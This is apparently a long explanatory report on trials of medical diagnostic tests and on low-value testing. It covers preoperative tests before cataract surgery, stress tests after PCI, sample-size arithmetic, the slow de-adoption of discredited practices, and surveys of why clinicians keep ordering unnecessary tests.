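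Unlike the tests before cataract surgery, the stress test seemed to affect how doctors treated patients. An invasive angiogram, an X-ray of the arteries taken through a catheter, was done in 12.3% of tested patients and 9.3% of the others. Repeat procedures to open an artery were also more common with testing (8.1% against 5.8%). The confidence intervals for both differences just include zero. The American College of Cardiology's *Surveillance Stress Testing After PCI* (2024) reports that among patients with disease in several arteries or in the left main artery, angiograms and repeat procedures were more than twice as common with testing, but outcomes were no better.

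A later meta-analysis, *Routine stress testing with subsequent coronary angiography versus standard of care*, pooled six trials with 6,290 patients. Routine testing led to significantly more repeat procedures at the original site but no significant difference in deaths or heart attacks, so the extra treatment did not seem to help. Inaccurate tests may be part of the problem, because in people without symptoms the angiogram often did not match the abnormal stress test.

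Rapid tests for bacteria in the blood can also change treatment without a clear benefit. *Automation and artificial intelligence in the clinical microbiology laboratory* describes a trial in which faster testing let doctors adjust antibiotics 14 hours sooner. A patient who had the faster test had a 48.8% chance of doing better overall than a patient who did not, where 50% would mean no difference.

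### How often trials of tests find a benefit

In *Diagnostic tests often fail to lead to changes in patient outcomes*, Siontis and colleagues (2014) examined 140 trials containing 153 comparisons. Testing significantly improved patients' outcomes in 28 of the comparisons (18%). If no test had any effect, about four of the 153 would show a significant benefit by chance. So most of the 28 benefits are probably real, unless journals were much more likely to publish successes than failures.

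Siontis and colleagues also checked whether more accurate tests benefited patients more, and found no link. The correlation between accuracy and benefit was −0.24, but its p-value of 0.51 suggests that it rests on only about ten trials, so it is weak evidence either way. The size of the benefit was also unrelated to how much a test changed the use of further tests (a correlation of 0.05) or treatments (0.18). Ferrante di Ruffano and Deeks object that a better test may improve decisions without changing how many patients get treated, because some people start a treatment they need while others avoid one they don't. This seems right, so counting treatments is a poor way to tell whether a test has improved decisions.

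The newer survey by El Dib and colleagues found even fewer successes. They identified 103 trials of diagnostic tests in a random sample of 7,500 records from MEDLINE, the main index of medical research. Only 12 of the trials reported a significant difference in an outcome that matters to patients, and 1 of the 41 that counted deaths found a difference in deaths.

But most of the trials were far too small, with a median of 248 patients. Of the 40 trials that found no significant difference in deaths, only two had enrolled enough people to reliably detect a 25% reduction. Of the 52 that found no significant difference in illness and complications, only 10 had. Most of the trials in the survey that found no difference therefore don't show that the test was useless. The cataract trials come much closer to showing that.

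One of the trials in which testing helped was of PET scans for patients with suspected lung cancer. An operation was futile for 41% of the patients who had the usual examinations (39 of 96) and for 21% of those who also had a PET scan (19 of 92). If a scan reveals cancer elsewhere in the body, the surgeon has a good reason not to open the chest, so the result can change a decision that matters a great deal to the patient.

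El Dib and colleagues excluded screening, but its record looks similar. AuntMinnie's *Study questions evidence that screening reduces mortality* reports that Ioannidis and colleagues looked for trials of 39 screening tests for major diseases. They found trial data for only 19, and few of the tests had a documented effect on deaths from the disease.

### Why large enough trials are rare

El Dib and colleagues estimated that MEDLINE contained about 781 trials of diagnostic tests by the end of 2013. A 2017 *BMJ* blog post reported more than 6,500 studies of diagnostic accuracy over 40 years. The second figure comes from a simple keyword search, so the comparison is rough, but accuracy studies are clearly much more common.

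One reason is the number of patients that a trial needs. For an outcome that either happens or doesn't, the usual approximation is

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where n is the number of patients in each group, p₁ is the risk without testing and p₂ is the risk with it. The 7.85 gives the trial an 80% chance of detecting the difference, with a 5% chance of a false alarm if there is none. Because the difference in risk is squared, halving it roughly quadruples the number of patients.

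Only about 3 in 1,000 patients go into hospital within a week of cataract surgery, according to *Hospitalization after Cataract Surgery in a Nationwide Managed-Care Population*. Suppose researchers wanted to know whether routine tests prevent some of these stays:

| Reduction in hospital stays from testing | Stays per 1,000 operations with testing | Operations needed in total |
| --- | --- | --- |
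| 50% | 1.5 | 31,000 |
| 25% | 2.25 | 146,000 |
| 10% | 2.7 | 991,000 |

Schein and colleagues' trial, with 19,557 operations, was very large for the field, but it was still too small to reliably detect even a halving of hospital stays.

Testing is also unlikely to have a large effect, because most test results do not change patients' care. *Exploration of reasons for primary care testing (the Why Test study)*, an audit of British general practices, found that 6.2% of tests led to a new or confirmed diagnosis and 15.9% to a change in medication. The reviewers could identify no consequence for 48.8%.

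In the example from Ferrante di Ruffano and Deeks, a new test changes treatment for 4% of patients. Suppose the new treatment cuts those patients' risk of a bad outcome from 20% to 10%. A trial of only those patients would need about 196 in each group. If researchers must enrol everyone, and the other 96% never have the bad outcome, they need about 5,800 per group, or 30 times as many. If the other 96% also face a 20% risk, the overall risk falls only from 20% to 19.6%, and the trial needs about 156,000 per group, nearly 800 times as many. Ferrante di Ruffano and Deeks assume a 25-fold increase, which is close to the best case.

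Researchers comparing two tests can avoid much of this problem by giving everyone both tests and randomising only the patients whose results disagree. The others would get the same treatment whichever test the doctor relied on. In the example, the trial would still have to test about 9,800 people but follow only 392. This doesn't work for a trial of testing against no testing, because the untested patients have no result to compare.

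### What the trials leave open

Rare harms are the hardest to rule out. According to Andersen, nobody in either group of the back pain trials turned out to have cancer, an infection or another serious disease. But if one such patient in 600 had a serious disease, there would still be about a 5% chance of finding none among 1,804. The cataract trials included only 61 hospital stays and three deaths, so they provide little evidence about whether testing prevents the worst complications.

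Testing could also help some patients even if it makes no difference on average. Schein and colleagues found no such benefit when they compared patients by age, sex, race and state of health, and Young and colleagues found no group whose blood sugar clearly responded better to testing. But such comparisons are much less precise than the main result. If researchers split a trial into two equal halves, the margin of error on the difference in effect between them is twice the margin on the overall effect. In Young and colleagues' trial, that margin would be about 0.38 points of haemoglobin A1c, so testing could have helped one half noticeably more than the other without the researchers detecting it. The results also don't apply to people the trials excluded, such as back pain patients with signs of serious disease.

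Patients may value reassurance even if their health doesn't change. Healio (2009) reports that 80% of patients in one back pain trial would have chosen an X-ray if offered one. Kendrick, Fielding and colleagues (2001), in *The role of radiography in primary care patients with low back pain*, recognised that both patients and doctors need reassurance that they are not missing something serious, but still advised against routine X-rays. A trial can measure whether people feel better for having had a test, but it can't determine how much a health system should pay for that reassurance. None of the cataract trials measured quality of life. Testing may not reassure patients anyway, since the patients who learned their MRI results felt less healthy than those who didn't.

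A trial also measures a test's value only in combination with the treatments available at the time. Arteries narrow again less often with stents that release a drug, and *Patient Management Following Percutaneous Coronary Intervention* explains that this has left fewer good reasons for routine stress tests. A better treatment for what a test finds could instead make a useless test worth doing. Patients' outcomes can take years to appear, and an abstract in *Methods for Evaluation of medical prediction Models, Tests And Biomarkers* points out that doctors may have changed the test or the treatment by then.

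## How use of a test changes after the evidence turns against it

Doctors can keep ordering a test after a trial shows it is useless, and many do so for years. Researchers track this mostly through insurance claims, the bills that doctors and hospitals send to insurers. Each claim carries codes for the service and the diagnosis, and a large insurer's claims cover millions of patients. Researchers can use these claims to get a good measure of how often doctors use a test, but can learn little from them about why.

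### Routine tests before cataract surgery

*Preoperative medical testing in Medicare patients undergoing cataract surgery* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2015) examined the claims of 440,857 patients who had the operation in 2011. The large trial of routine tests had found no benefit 11 years earlier, yet 53% of these patients had at least one test in the month before surgery.

Older people often have blood tests and electrocardiograms anyway, so surgery was not the reason for all of these tests. Chen and colleagues estimated the extra testing by comparing the month before surgery with the 11 months before that. Spending on tests was $4.8 million, or 42%, above the usual monthly amount. By this estimate, about 70% of the month's spending on tests would have happened without the operation. Spending on office visits rose more, by $12.4 million, or 78%.

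UCSF's *Unnecessary Preoperative Testing Still Done on Cataract Patients* (2015) reports that a small group of ophthalmologists accounted for over 84% of the extra tests. While 36% of ophthalmologists had more than three quarters of their patients tested, most did not seem to do any additional testing before surgery. Whether a patient was tested depended more on the ophthalmologist than on the patient's age or health. But the claims did not show whether the ophthalmologist, the anaesthetist or the patient's own doctor had ordered the tests, so some ophthalmologists may have worked with colleagues who insisted on them.

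Three later studies give very different figures. *Prevalence and Cost of Care Cascades After Low-Value Preoperative Electrocardiogram* (Ganguli, Lupo and colleagues, 2019) covers only electrocardiograms, in Medicare patients without known heart disease. *Variability and Costs of Low-Value Preoperative Testing for Cataract Surgery* (Mudumbai, Pershing and colleagues, 2021) uses records from the Veterans Health Administration, which runs public hospitals for US military veterans. *Prevalence and Cost of Routine Preoperative Care for Low-Risk Cataract Surgery* (Rung, Aliu and colleagues, 2023) uses the most recent insurance claims of the three, from people aged 65 or over with a private insurer based in Pennsylvania.

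| Study | Year of surgery | What counted as a preoperative test | Share tested |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chen and colleagues | 2011 | Any preoperative test in the month before surgery | 53% |
| Ganguli and colleagues | 2014–2015 | An electrocardiogram coded as preoperative, with no symptom to explain it | 11% |
| Mudumbai and colleagues | 2016–2017 | Any of eight tests in the month before surgery, after a visit to a preoperative or eye clinic | 48% |
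| Rung and colleagues | 2018–2021 | Tests in the month before surgery, identified from procedure and diagnosis codes | Up to 23% |

The table's figures of 53% and 23% are based on different patients and definitions, so they do not show that testing fell. Rung and colleagues concluded that testing was about as common as before the Choosing Wisely campaign began in 2012.

Estimates of routine testing depend heavily on how researchers define a routine test, because a code doesn't record what the doctor was thinking. Earlier research suggested that more than a quarter of American cataract patients had a preoperative electrocardiogram. Ganguli and colleagues found 11%, at least partly because they required a diagnosis code that linked the test to the operation. They left out another 5,885 patients whose heart tests might or might not have been routine. A looser rule would catch routine tests that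 doctors coded carelessly, but it would also include tests that doctors ordered for a good reason.

Testing also depended heavily on the hospital where the operation took place. In the veterans' system, some hospitals tested almost all their cataract patients and others almost none, although the doctors are salaried and gain nothing from ordering more tests. Rung and colleagues found that the surgical facility was a better predictor of testing than which doctors cared for the patient. Differences between patients are unlikely to explain such a wide gap, so at least some of the testing probably comes from local rules or habits.

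### What an unnecessary test leads to

An electrocardiogram costs Medicare only about $50, but an abnormal result can start a care cascade. Ganguli and colleagues counted further heart tests, treatments, visits to heart specialists, hospital stays and new heart diagnoses in the 90 days after each preoperative electrocardiogram. Of the 12,408 patients who had the electrocardiogram, 15.9% had at least one event that could have been part of a cascade.

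Some of those events would have happened anyway, so the researchers subtracted the rate among 97,775 cataract patients who had no heart test before surgery. After adjustment for age, illness and other differences, the electrocardiogram was associated with 10.9 extra events per 100 patients. The figure drops to 5.1 if the further heart tests before surgery were also routine, rather than a response to the first result. Most of the extra events were tests, with 2.9 extra heart ultrasounds and 2.0 extra stress tests per 100 patients, but only 0.15 extra cardiac catheterisations, in which doctors thread a tube into the heart.

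The extra events cost about $565 per patient. The study used a 20% sample of Medicare patients, so the national estimate is 5 × 12,408 × $565, or about $35 million a year. The electrocardiograms themselves cost $3.3 million.

The $35 million may be too high. Total Medicare spending over the same 90 days was $1,707 higher for patients who had the electrocardiogram, about three times the $565 attributed to the counted events. Either the cascades included kinds of care that the researchers did not count, or doctors had tested patients who were sicker in ways that don't appear in claims. If those patients were sicker, some of the $565 would also be due to their illness rather than the test.

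The size of a cascade also depends on which services researchers include. *Prevalence and Cost of Care Cascades Following Low-Value Preoperative Electrocardiogram* (Pickering, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) reported 52 extra services per 100 veterans, far more than in Medicare, but the services cost only $138 per veteran. Most were repeat tests, follow-up scans and visits. *Assessment of Prevalence and Cost of Care Cascades After Routine Testing* found cascades outside surgery too, after electrocardiograms and urine tests at the annual check-ups of healthy older adults.

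Testing may also delay the operation, which matters because people with cataracts see badly and fall more often. *Preoperative Medical Testing and Falls in Medicare Beneficiaries Awaiting Cataract Surgery* (Chen, McLeod and colleagues, 2021) found that patients waited about eight days longer if their doctor tested at least three quarters of patients. Within 90 days of the eye measurement that precedes surgery, 1.0% of these patients had a fall, compared with 0.7% of the patients of doctors who tested less. After adjustment for other differences, the odds of a fall were 10% higher (margin of error 3% to 19%). If the longer wait caused the extra falls, adjusting for its length should have removed most of this difference, but the odds were still 7% higher. The evidence that testing delays surgery is therefore much stronger than the evidence that testing causes falls.

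### Heart tests in Medicare

Some low-value tests have become less common. Kini, Viragh and colleagues (2019), in *Trends in High- and Low-Value Cardiovascular Diagnostic Testing*, used a 5% sample of patients in traditional Medicare, which is largely fee-for-service, meaning that it pays for each test or procedure performed. They counted routine stress tests in the two years after PCI or bypass surgery, an operation that routes blood around a blocked heart artery. The share of patients who had one rose slightly from 47.4% in 2000 to 49.2% in 2003, and then fell steadily to 30.8% in 2014. (The series stops two years before the rest of the study because each patient needed two years of follow-up.)

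The POST-PCI trial cannot explain this fall, because it came out only in 2022. Medicare began cutting its fees for heart tests in 2004, and the American College of Cardiology began work on criteria for appropriate heart imaging in 2005. Both may have contributed, as may the spread of drug-releasing stents. Kini and colleagues saw no change in the trend after the criteria appeared or after Choosing Wisely began. They could not test for a change after the fee cuts, because Medicare phased the cuts in over several years and at different times for different tests.

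Stress testing before low-risk surgery, by contrast, rose from 2.4% of operations in 2000 to 3.8% in 2008, then fell to 2.5% in 2016. A study whose data started in 2008 would have shown this low-value testing falling by a third, although it was no rarer in 2016 than in 2000.

While doctors cut back on some heart tests, they made more use of a recommended check of how well the heart pumps. The share of heart attack patients who had this check rose from 85.7% to 89.5%, and the share of heart failure patients who had it rose from 72.6% to 80.1%. The fee cuts probably affected this check less, because Medicare pays hospitals a fixed amount for these patients' stays, whatever tests they have. The increase is therefore weak evidence that doctors dropped other tests because they were useless rather than because fees fell.

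Kini and colleagues' definition of a low-value test also has a weakness. It excludes stress tests followed within 30 days by another PCI or bypass operation, on the assumption that those tests were needed. But in the trials, routine stress tests led to more repeat procedures without preventing deaths or heart attacks, so the count leaves out some of the tests with the largest consequences. Including them gave a similar trend, so the fall in low-value testing seems real.

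### How long it takes for use to halve

A half-life makes it easier to compare declines that researchers measured over different periods. If use falls by the same percentage every year, the time it takes to halve is

T = t × ln 2 / ln(start ÷ end)

where t is the number of years between the two measurements and ln is the natural logarithm. For stress tests after PCI or bypass surgery, use fell from 49.2% to 30.8% in the 11 years from 2003 to 2014, so T = 11 × 0.693 / ln(49.2 ÷ 30.8) = 7.62 / 0.468, or about 16 years. If the decline continued at that pace, the tests would not fall below 5% of patients until the 2050s.

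This is an illustration rather than a forecast, because the answer depends heavily on the assumed starting year and on the assumption that use is falling toward zero. Some of the patients may have had a good reason, not shown in the claims, for a stress test. If such patients made up 20% of the total, only the part above 20% could fall.

| Starting year | Level towards which use is falling | Half-life |
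| --- | --- | --- |
| 2003 | 0% | 16 years |
| 2000 | 0% | 23 years |
| 2003 | 20% | 8 years |

The use of stress tests before low-risk surgery had a half-life of about 13 years, measured from its peak in 2008. Measured from 2000, it had no half-life because there was no overall decline. A payer can bring use down much faster than these rates, as Ontario did when it stopped paying for most vitamin D tests.

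### Two treatments that trials found harmful

Researchers need frequent measurements before and after a trial's publication to see whether the trial itself changes practice. For each of two treatments, a prominent trial found harm and researchers then ran an interrupted time series, which tracks use more closely than the data on the heart tests do.

The first treatment is a pair of drugs, epoetin and darbepoetin, that stimulate the body to make red blood cells. Doctors give them for the anaemia that comes with chronic kidney disease. In October 2009 the TREAT trial found that using darbepoetin to reach a high level of haemoglobin did not prevent deaths, heart problems or kidney failure, and increased the risk of stroke.

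Use of both drugs was already falling. Vu, Zhou and colleagues (2021) found in *Uptake of evidence by physicians* that among commercially insured patients, epoetin use dropped from 16% in January 2007 to 10% just before the trial, and darbepoetin use from 12% to 8%. At those rates, use would halve in about 4 years for epoetin and 4.6 years for darbepoetin. Doctors may have been responding to safety concerns raised by trials published in 1998 and 2006.

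The decline in use of darbepoetin, the drug TREAT tested, did not speed up after the trial. Among commercially insured patients, it slowed from 0.13 percentage points a month to 0.03. Some slowing is normal when there is less use left to cut, but with a steady half-life, use would still have fallen by about 0.10 points a month. Use of epoetin, which the trial did not test, fell faster than before in all three patient groups the researchers followed. The researchers suggest that some doctors distrusted the trial because more patients in the placebo group had received intravenous iron.

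The clearest response came in June 2011, when the FDA strengthened its warning about both drugs. Darbepoetin use immediately dropped by 0.6 to 1.3 percentage points, depending on the group. A study that compared only 2007 with 2015 could easily have attributed the decline to TREAT, even though it began before the trial's results and sped up for the drug TREAT did not test.

The other treatment is tight glucose control, in which intensive care staff give insulin to keep patients' blood sugar close to normal. A trial in 2001 supported it, but in 2009 a large trial called NICE-SUGAR found that more patients died with tight control than without it. *Effect of Published Scientific Evidence on Glycemic Control in Adult Intensive Care* (Niven, Rubenfeld and colleagues, 2015) examined whether American units then dropped the practice.

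The American College of Physicians' *ICUs were faster to adopt tight glycemic control than to deadopt it* (2015) reports on records of more than 300,000 patients in 113 intensive care units from 2001 to 2012. Before either trial, 17.2% of patients had tight control. Control gradually tightened after the first trial but changed little after the second, NICE-SUGAR. Official advice did change after NICE-SUGAR and several observational studies, according to a Dutch study, *Trends in practice of blood glucose control in critically ill patients* (2015).

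Intensive care units had responded to the 2001 trial, so a general unwillingness among doctors to read trials can't explain the difference. One possible reason is that the anaemia drugs had been under suspicion for years before TREAT, whereas tight blood sugar control had been spreading until NICE-SUGAR. Another is that the FDA can change the warning on a drug's label, while a blood sugar target has no label. Use of the tested treatment did not fall sharply in either case after the result came out.

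### Refuted claims that researchers still cite

Doctors may also keep reading favourable accounts of a practice in the research literature. *Persistence of Contradicted Claims in the Literature* (Tatsioni, Bonitsis and Ioannidis, 2007) followed two famous studies from 1993, in which people who took vitamin E had about 40% fewer heart problems. Neither study was randomised. In 2000 a large randomised trial, HOPE, found no benefit, and in 2004 a meta-analysis concluded that high doses slightly increased the risk of death.

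Two readers judged whether later articles that cited the 1993 studies were favourable to vitamin E:

| Year of citing article | Favourable | Mixed | Unfavourable |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1997 | 77% | 21% | 2% |
| 2001 | 57% | 29% | 14% |
| 2005 | 50% | 16% | 34% |

Two other refuted claims kept at least as much support. In 2006, about ten years after trials contradicted the claim that beta-carotene protects against cancer, 62.5% of the articles citing a 1981 review on the subject still supported it. For the claim that oestrogen protects against Alzheimer's disease, the share was 61.7% two years after the main trial.

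These percentages overstate how many researchers still believed the claims. As Tatsioni and colleagues recognised, researchers who no longer believed in vitamin E had little reason to cite the original studies, so the sample overrepresents its defenders. By 2006, citations of the two studies had fallen to 20% of their peak, compared with 55% for everything else the same journal published in 1993. Tatsioni and colleagues read every third citing article from 1997 and every one from 2005. Adjusting for this, the number of favourable articles probably fell from about 120 to 28. Most of the change came from people who stopped mentioning the claim, and relatively few wrote that it was wrong.

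The remaining supporters often did not discuss the contrary evidence. Articles that also cited the HOPE trial were far less likely to be favourable, and the articles that supported beta-carotene did not consider the trials against it. All the articles citing the beta-carotene review, and 96% of those citing the oestrogen study, appeared in specialist journals, so a doctor or researcher who reads mainly in one specialty could have gone years without seeing a refutation. But all three examples are treatments or supplements, and nobody seems to have done a similar count for a discredited test.

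### Recent national trends

Low-value care was still common in Medicare long after evidence had turned against many of the services. *Projected Savings From Reducing Low-Value Services in Medicare* (2025) counted 2.6 million cases a year of 47 low-value services between 2018 and 2020. They cost Medicare $3.6 billion a year and patients another $800 million. Four of the five most common services were scans or X-rays, for complaints such as headache, fainting and low back pain. Screening for lung disease and for bacteria in the urine cost the most. These are the newest figures, but they do not show whether use was rising or falling.

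Use rose in other data. *Discrepancies Among Hospitals and Regions in the Provision of Low-Value Care* followed seven services among roughly 23 million insured people and found an increase from 151 to 186 episodes per 10,000 people between 2013 and 2017. Chest X-rays, heart ultrasounds and stress tests before surgery all became more common, and only one of the seven declined.

Figures from traditional Medicare may not represent older Americans in general, because many now belong to Medicare Advantage plans, which private insurers run with public money. *Evaluation of Low-Value Services Across Major Medicare Advantage Insurers and Traditional Medicare* (Duggan, Beckman and colleagues, 2024) compared about six million people and found less low-value care in the private plans overall, although some large insurers did no better than traditional Medicare. As patients move between the two systems,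 the rate of low-value care in traditional Medicare can change even if doctors order the same tests as before.

Studies seldom run long enough to show whether use of a test rises again after it falls. The glucose study stopped three years after NICE-SUGAR, and the series on stress tests after PCI ended while use was still falling. The pandemic gave researchers an unplanned opportunity to look for a rebound, because it interrupted useful and useless care together. *Increased spending on low-value care during the COVID-19 pandemic in Virginia* examined more than 40 million claims for 11 services that are only sometimes appropriate.

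In Virginia, low-value use fell to 45% of its earlier rate at the start of the pandemic, and appropriate use fell to 51%. By 2021, appropriate use was still 4% below its earlier level, while low-value use had risen above its earlier level. Low-value care made up 23% of the claims studied in 2019, 24% in 2020 and 26% in 2021. Laboratory tests before surgery were the most common kind of low-value care. Doctors had cut back because of an emergency, not because they had changed their minds about the tests, so use may return less often after a deliberate decision to stop.

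## Surveys and interviews on why clinicians keep ordering

Insurance claims show how often doctors order a useless test but not why, so researchers have also asked the doctors. *Determinants for the use and de-implementation of low-value care in health care* (Augustsson, Ingvarsson and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 101 studies from 2013 to 2018, 92 of which looked at what makes low-value care more or less common. About half of the practices in those 92 studies were tests or scans, and most of the rest were prescriptions.

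Augustsson and colleagues sorted the influences into six groups. A study could report several influences, so the counts add up to more than 92.

| Group | Examples | Links to more low-value care | Links to less |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Patients | Age, illness, expectations | 72 | 12 |
| Professionals | Training, habit, fear of being sued | 47 | 12 |
| Outside setting | Insurance, payment, region | 42 | 15 |
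| Workplace | Time pressure, standing orders, equipment | 50 | 10 |
| Process | Staff meetings, reviews of medication | 0 | 4 |
| Evidence and the practice itself | Conflicting guidelines | 11 | 0 |

The counts partly reflect what is easy to study. Half of the 72 links for patients concern characteristics such as age and sex, which are in any medical record. The review also did not measure how strong each influence was. But all 16 studies that examined patients' expectations linked those expectations to more low-value care, and fear of being sued came up often among professionals.

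### The reasons physicians give

*Overtreatment in the United States* (Lyu, Xu and colleagues, 2017) surveyed 2,106 American physicians, whose median estimate was that about a quarter of the tests in their specialty were unnecessary. PerryUndem's *Unnecessary Tests and Procedures In the Health Care System* (2014) reports a telephone survey that asked physicians about their own practice. The ABIM Foundation, which launched Choosing Wisely, commissioned that survey. Healio's *Choosing Wisely Helpful, But Many Physicians Unaware of the Campaign* (2017) describes a second telephone survey, which Colla and Mainor analysed. *Perspectives on low-value care and barriers to de-implementation among primary care physicians* (Raudasoja, Tikkinen and colleagues, 2024) covered Austria, Finland, Greece, Italy, Japan and Sweden.

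| Survey | Physicians who answered | Question | Most common answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lyu and colleagues | 2,106 | Top three reasons for overuse nationally | Fear of malpractice claims 85%, patient pressure 59%, trouble getting earlier records 38% |
| PerryUndem | 600 | Major reasons in their own practice | Malpractice concerns 52%, "just to be safe" 36%, wanting more information 30% |
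| Colla and Mainor | 601 | Reasons for low-value care | Malpractice concerns 87%, wanting more information 84%, "just to be safe" 78% |
| Raudasoja and colleagues | 1,220 | Important barriers to cutting low-value care in their own practice | Patients' expectations 85%, patients' requests 83%, fear of medical error 81%, lack of time 81% |

The 52% in the first telephone survey includes only physicians who called fear of lawsuits a major reason, while the 87% in the second seems to also include those who called it a minor one. The rise therefore probably doesn't mean that the fear spread.

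The pressures also vary by specialty. *Physician Perceptions of Choosing Wisely and Drivers of Overuse* (2016) surveyed 584 physicians in a large Massachusetts group. Surgeons were the most worried about malpractice, scoring 63 on a 100-point scale, compared with 58 for primary care physicians and 51 for other medical specialists. Primary care physicians were the most likely to feel pressure from patients to order tests and procedures (68%, compared with 58% of medical specialists and 56% of surgeons). Overall, 62% of the physicians found the uncertainty in patient care disconcerting, and this discomfort was about equally common in all three groups.

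### Tests that nobody clearly decides to order

Staff do much routine testing by default, without deciding whether each patient needs it, because their department has added the test to its policy or standard set of orders. Leaving the test out requires somebody to notice it, judge it unnecessary and perhaps explain why. Parker, Shahid and colleagues (2022), in *Using theories and frameworks to understand how to reduce low-value healthcare*, note that overuse often comes from such built-in routines, which are hard to change.

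In *Beyond guideline knowledge* (2023), Jasaui, Mortazhejri and colleagues interviewed 16 clinicians in Alberta about electrocardiograms and chest X-rays before low-risk surgery. Ten thought the tests unnecessary for these patients, and ten said they were too easy to order. One internist said of electrocardiograms, "I have to have a really good reason not to order one". Four described clinics where staff did the tests before the doctor saw the patient, in one case because waiting would hold up a busy clinic.

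The surgeon, the anaesthetist and the preoperative clinic also share responsibility for preoperative tests. The surgeon usually sees the patient first and doesn't know which tests the anaesthetist will want. The anaesthetist may cancel the operation on the day if a result is missing, whereas ordering an extra test is little trouble for the surgeon. In Newfoundland, a surgeon interviewed for *Barriers to reducing preoperative testing for low-risk surgical procedures* described the solution as "let's do everything and that way there's no way they can cancel them". The anaesthetist may think the tests are pointless, but by then they have often been done. Six of the Alberta clinicians said it was hard to cancel a colleague's order.

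When anyone can order a test and hardly anyone can cancel it, testing can be common even if each clinician seldom orders it. If clinician i orders the test for a share pᵢ of healthy patients, independently of the others, the share of patients who have it is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃)

If three clinicians see the same patients and each independently orders a test for 20% of them, 49% of the patients are tested (1 − 0.8³). If one of the three stops ordering it, 36% are still tested.

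Some results don't reach the person who could use them. Three of the 17 clinicians in the Newfoundland study said anaesthetists don't always see results, because the laboratory sends them to the surgeon whose name is on the order. The surgeon may not have chosen the test either. One surgeon's secretary had a stamp with the surgeon's signature and arranged tests that the surgeon never saw.

All 17 clinicians in Newfoundland said they were comfortable not ordering the tests, yet in three other provinces, tests preceded between 18% and 36% of low-risk operations. The interviewees may have been unusually careful, since researchers found them through colleagues' recommendations. The way hospitals organise testing may also produce tests that few of the clinicians want. *Anesthesiologists' and surgeons' perceptions about routine pre-operative testing in low-risk patients* (Patey, Islam and colleagues,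 2012) had already reported the same confusion over responsibility in Ontario. The agreement between the three provinces' interview studies is weaker evidence than agreement between independent studies would be, because the two later teams based their questions on Patey and colleagues' interviews and shared some researchers.

### Why a missed case weighs more than the harm from testing

If a doctor skips a test and the patient later turns out to have a serious disease, the doctor may well hear about it and know which decision to regret. The harm from an unnecessary test is harder to see because it is spread over many patients, and other clinicians often deal with the false alarms. A patient who gets a false alarm may even be grateful for the test.

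One internist in Alberta imagined a patient coming back after six months with lung cancer that a chest X-ray could have found. Augustsson and colleagues cite a study of unnecessary scans in which clinicians gave more weight to the risk of missing a diagnosis than to the risk of exposing patients to radiation.

Suppose doctors test 1,000 healthy patients before surgery. In one of them, the test finds a serious disease early, which is worth 100 points to that patient. It also leads to false alarms and delays that cost 50 other patients 4 points each, or 200 points in total. Overall, testing leaves the patients 100 points worse off. But a doctor who notices only 20 of the 200 points of harm will think testing has gained 80. Such a doctor orders the test whenever

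q × B > s × H

where q is the chance that the test finds the disease, B is the benefit of finding it, H is the average harm per patient tested, and s is the share of that harm the doctor notices. In the example, q × B is 0.1 and H is 0.2, so testing looks worthwhile to any doctor who notices less than half of the harm. The doctor doesn't have to be selfish or afraid of a lawsuit to make this mistake.

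If this happens often, clinicians should underestimate harm more often than they overestimate it. *Clinicians' Expectations of the Benefits and Harms of Treatments, Screening, and Tests* (Hoffmann and Del Mar, 2017) reviewed 48 studies with 13,011 clinicians; 28 of the studies dealt with imaging or screening. Most clinicians underestimated the harm for 20 of 58 outcomes and overestimated it for only 3. They overestimated the benefit for 7 of 22 outcomes and underestimated it for 2. These errors tend in the direction the example predicts, but for the other 35 harm outcomes, no majority erred in either direction. Most clinicians gave a correct estimate for only 3 of 28 benefit outcomes and 9 of 69 harm outcomes.

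### What patients expect

Patients' errors are more one-sided. *Patients' expectations of the benefits and harms of treatments, screening, and tests* (Hoffmann and Del Mar, 2015), an earlier review of 35 studies with 27,323 patients, found that most patients overestimated the benefit for 22 of 34 outcomes and underestimated the harm for 10 of 15. Nearly all the studies concerned treatments or screening, and only three were about other tests.

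A patient who expects too much from a test may ask for it. In the ABIM Foundation's 2014 survey, 47% of physicians said patients requested an unnecessary test or procedure at least once a week. Most patients seem to accept a refusal, since 70% of the physicians said patients always or often followed their advice to avoid it.

The survey also asked physicians what they would do if a patient insisted on a test that the physician knew was unnecessary. 40% said they would refuse. KFF Health News reports that 48% would advise against the test but order it anyway, and another 5% would just order it. Physicians who saw at least 100 patients a week were more likely to order the test than those who saw fewer (61% versus 48%), perhaps because explaining a refusal takes time.

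Doctors who give in to patients to keep them happy may gain little. Sanghavi, McWilliams and colleagues (2021), in *Association of Low-Value Care Exposure With Health Care Experience Ratings*, studied the patients of 100,743 primary care professionals. Patient groups that received more low-value care did not rate their doctor or their care much differently. Waiting-room time was the only rating clearly linked to low-value care. But these are averages over a few hundred patients per professional, so they can't show how one insistent patient reacts to being refused.

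### Knowledge, training and specialty

Doctors might also order useless tests because they don't know the tests are useless. The American Board of Internal Medicine (ABIM), which certifies internists, runs an assessment in which physicians answer 30 questions every three months. ABIM's *Study associates higher LKA scores with lower use of low-value services* (2026) describes a study in *JAMA Internal Medicine* in which Vandergrift and colleagues compared the first-year scores of 7,089 internists with the care of about 900,000 of their Medicare patients. Of the patients whose doctors scored in the top quarter, 28.6% received at least one of 25 low-value services, compared with 31.0% of those whose doctors scored in the bottom quarter.

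The gap was widest for diagnostic and preventive tests (8.7% against 10.4%) and narrowest for imaging (13.2% against 13.8%). Much of the overall difference came from two tests, a thyroid hormone test in patients with an underactive thyroid and prostate cancer screening in men aged 75 or over.

Almanac's *Low-value Services and Longitudinal Knowledge Assessment Performance* (2026) notes that the study was cross-sectional. It compared different doctors over the same period, so it can't show that a doctor who learns more will order less. High scorers may also work in better-run practices, and ABIM, which employs the study's lead and senior authors, has an interest in showing that its assessment matters. Even if knowledge explained the whole difference, bringing every internist to the top-scoring quarter's rate would lower the share of patients who receive low-value care only from about 30% to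 28.6%. General medical knowledge differs from knowing that a particular test is useless, but most of the clinicians in the Canadian interviews seemed to have that specific knowledge too.

Evidence on seniority is mixed. Augustsson and colleagues found no consistent link between low-value care and clinicians' age or length of experience, although inadequate training was associated with more of it. *Identifying drivers of health care value* cites a study of 6,873 American primary care physicians in which recent graduates' patients had lower spending on low-value care. Younger doctors may have trained after the evidence changed, but they may also have less say over what their workplace does. In a hierarchical workplace with little debate, a junior doctor who doubts a test has good reason to order it anyway. One study in Augustsson and colleagues' review attributed low-value primary care partly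 to this kind of culture.

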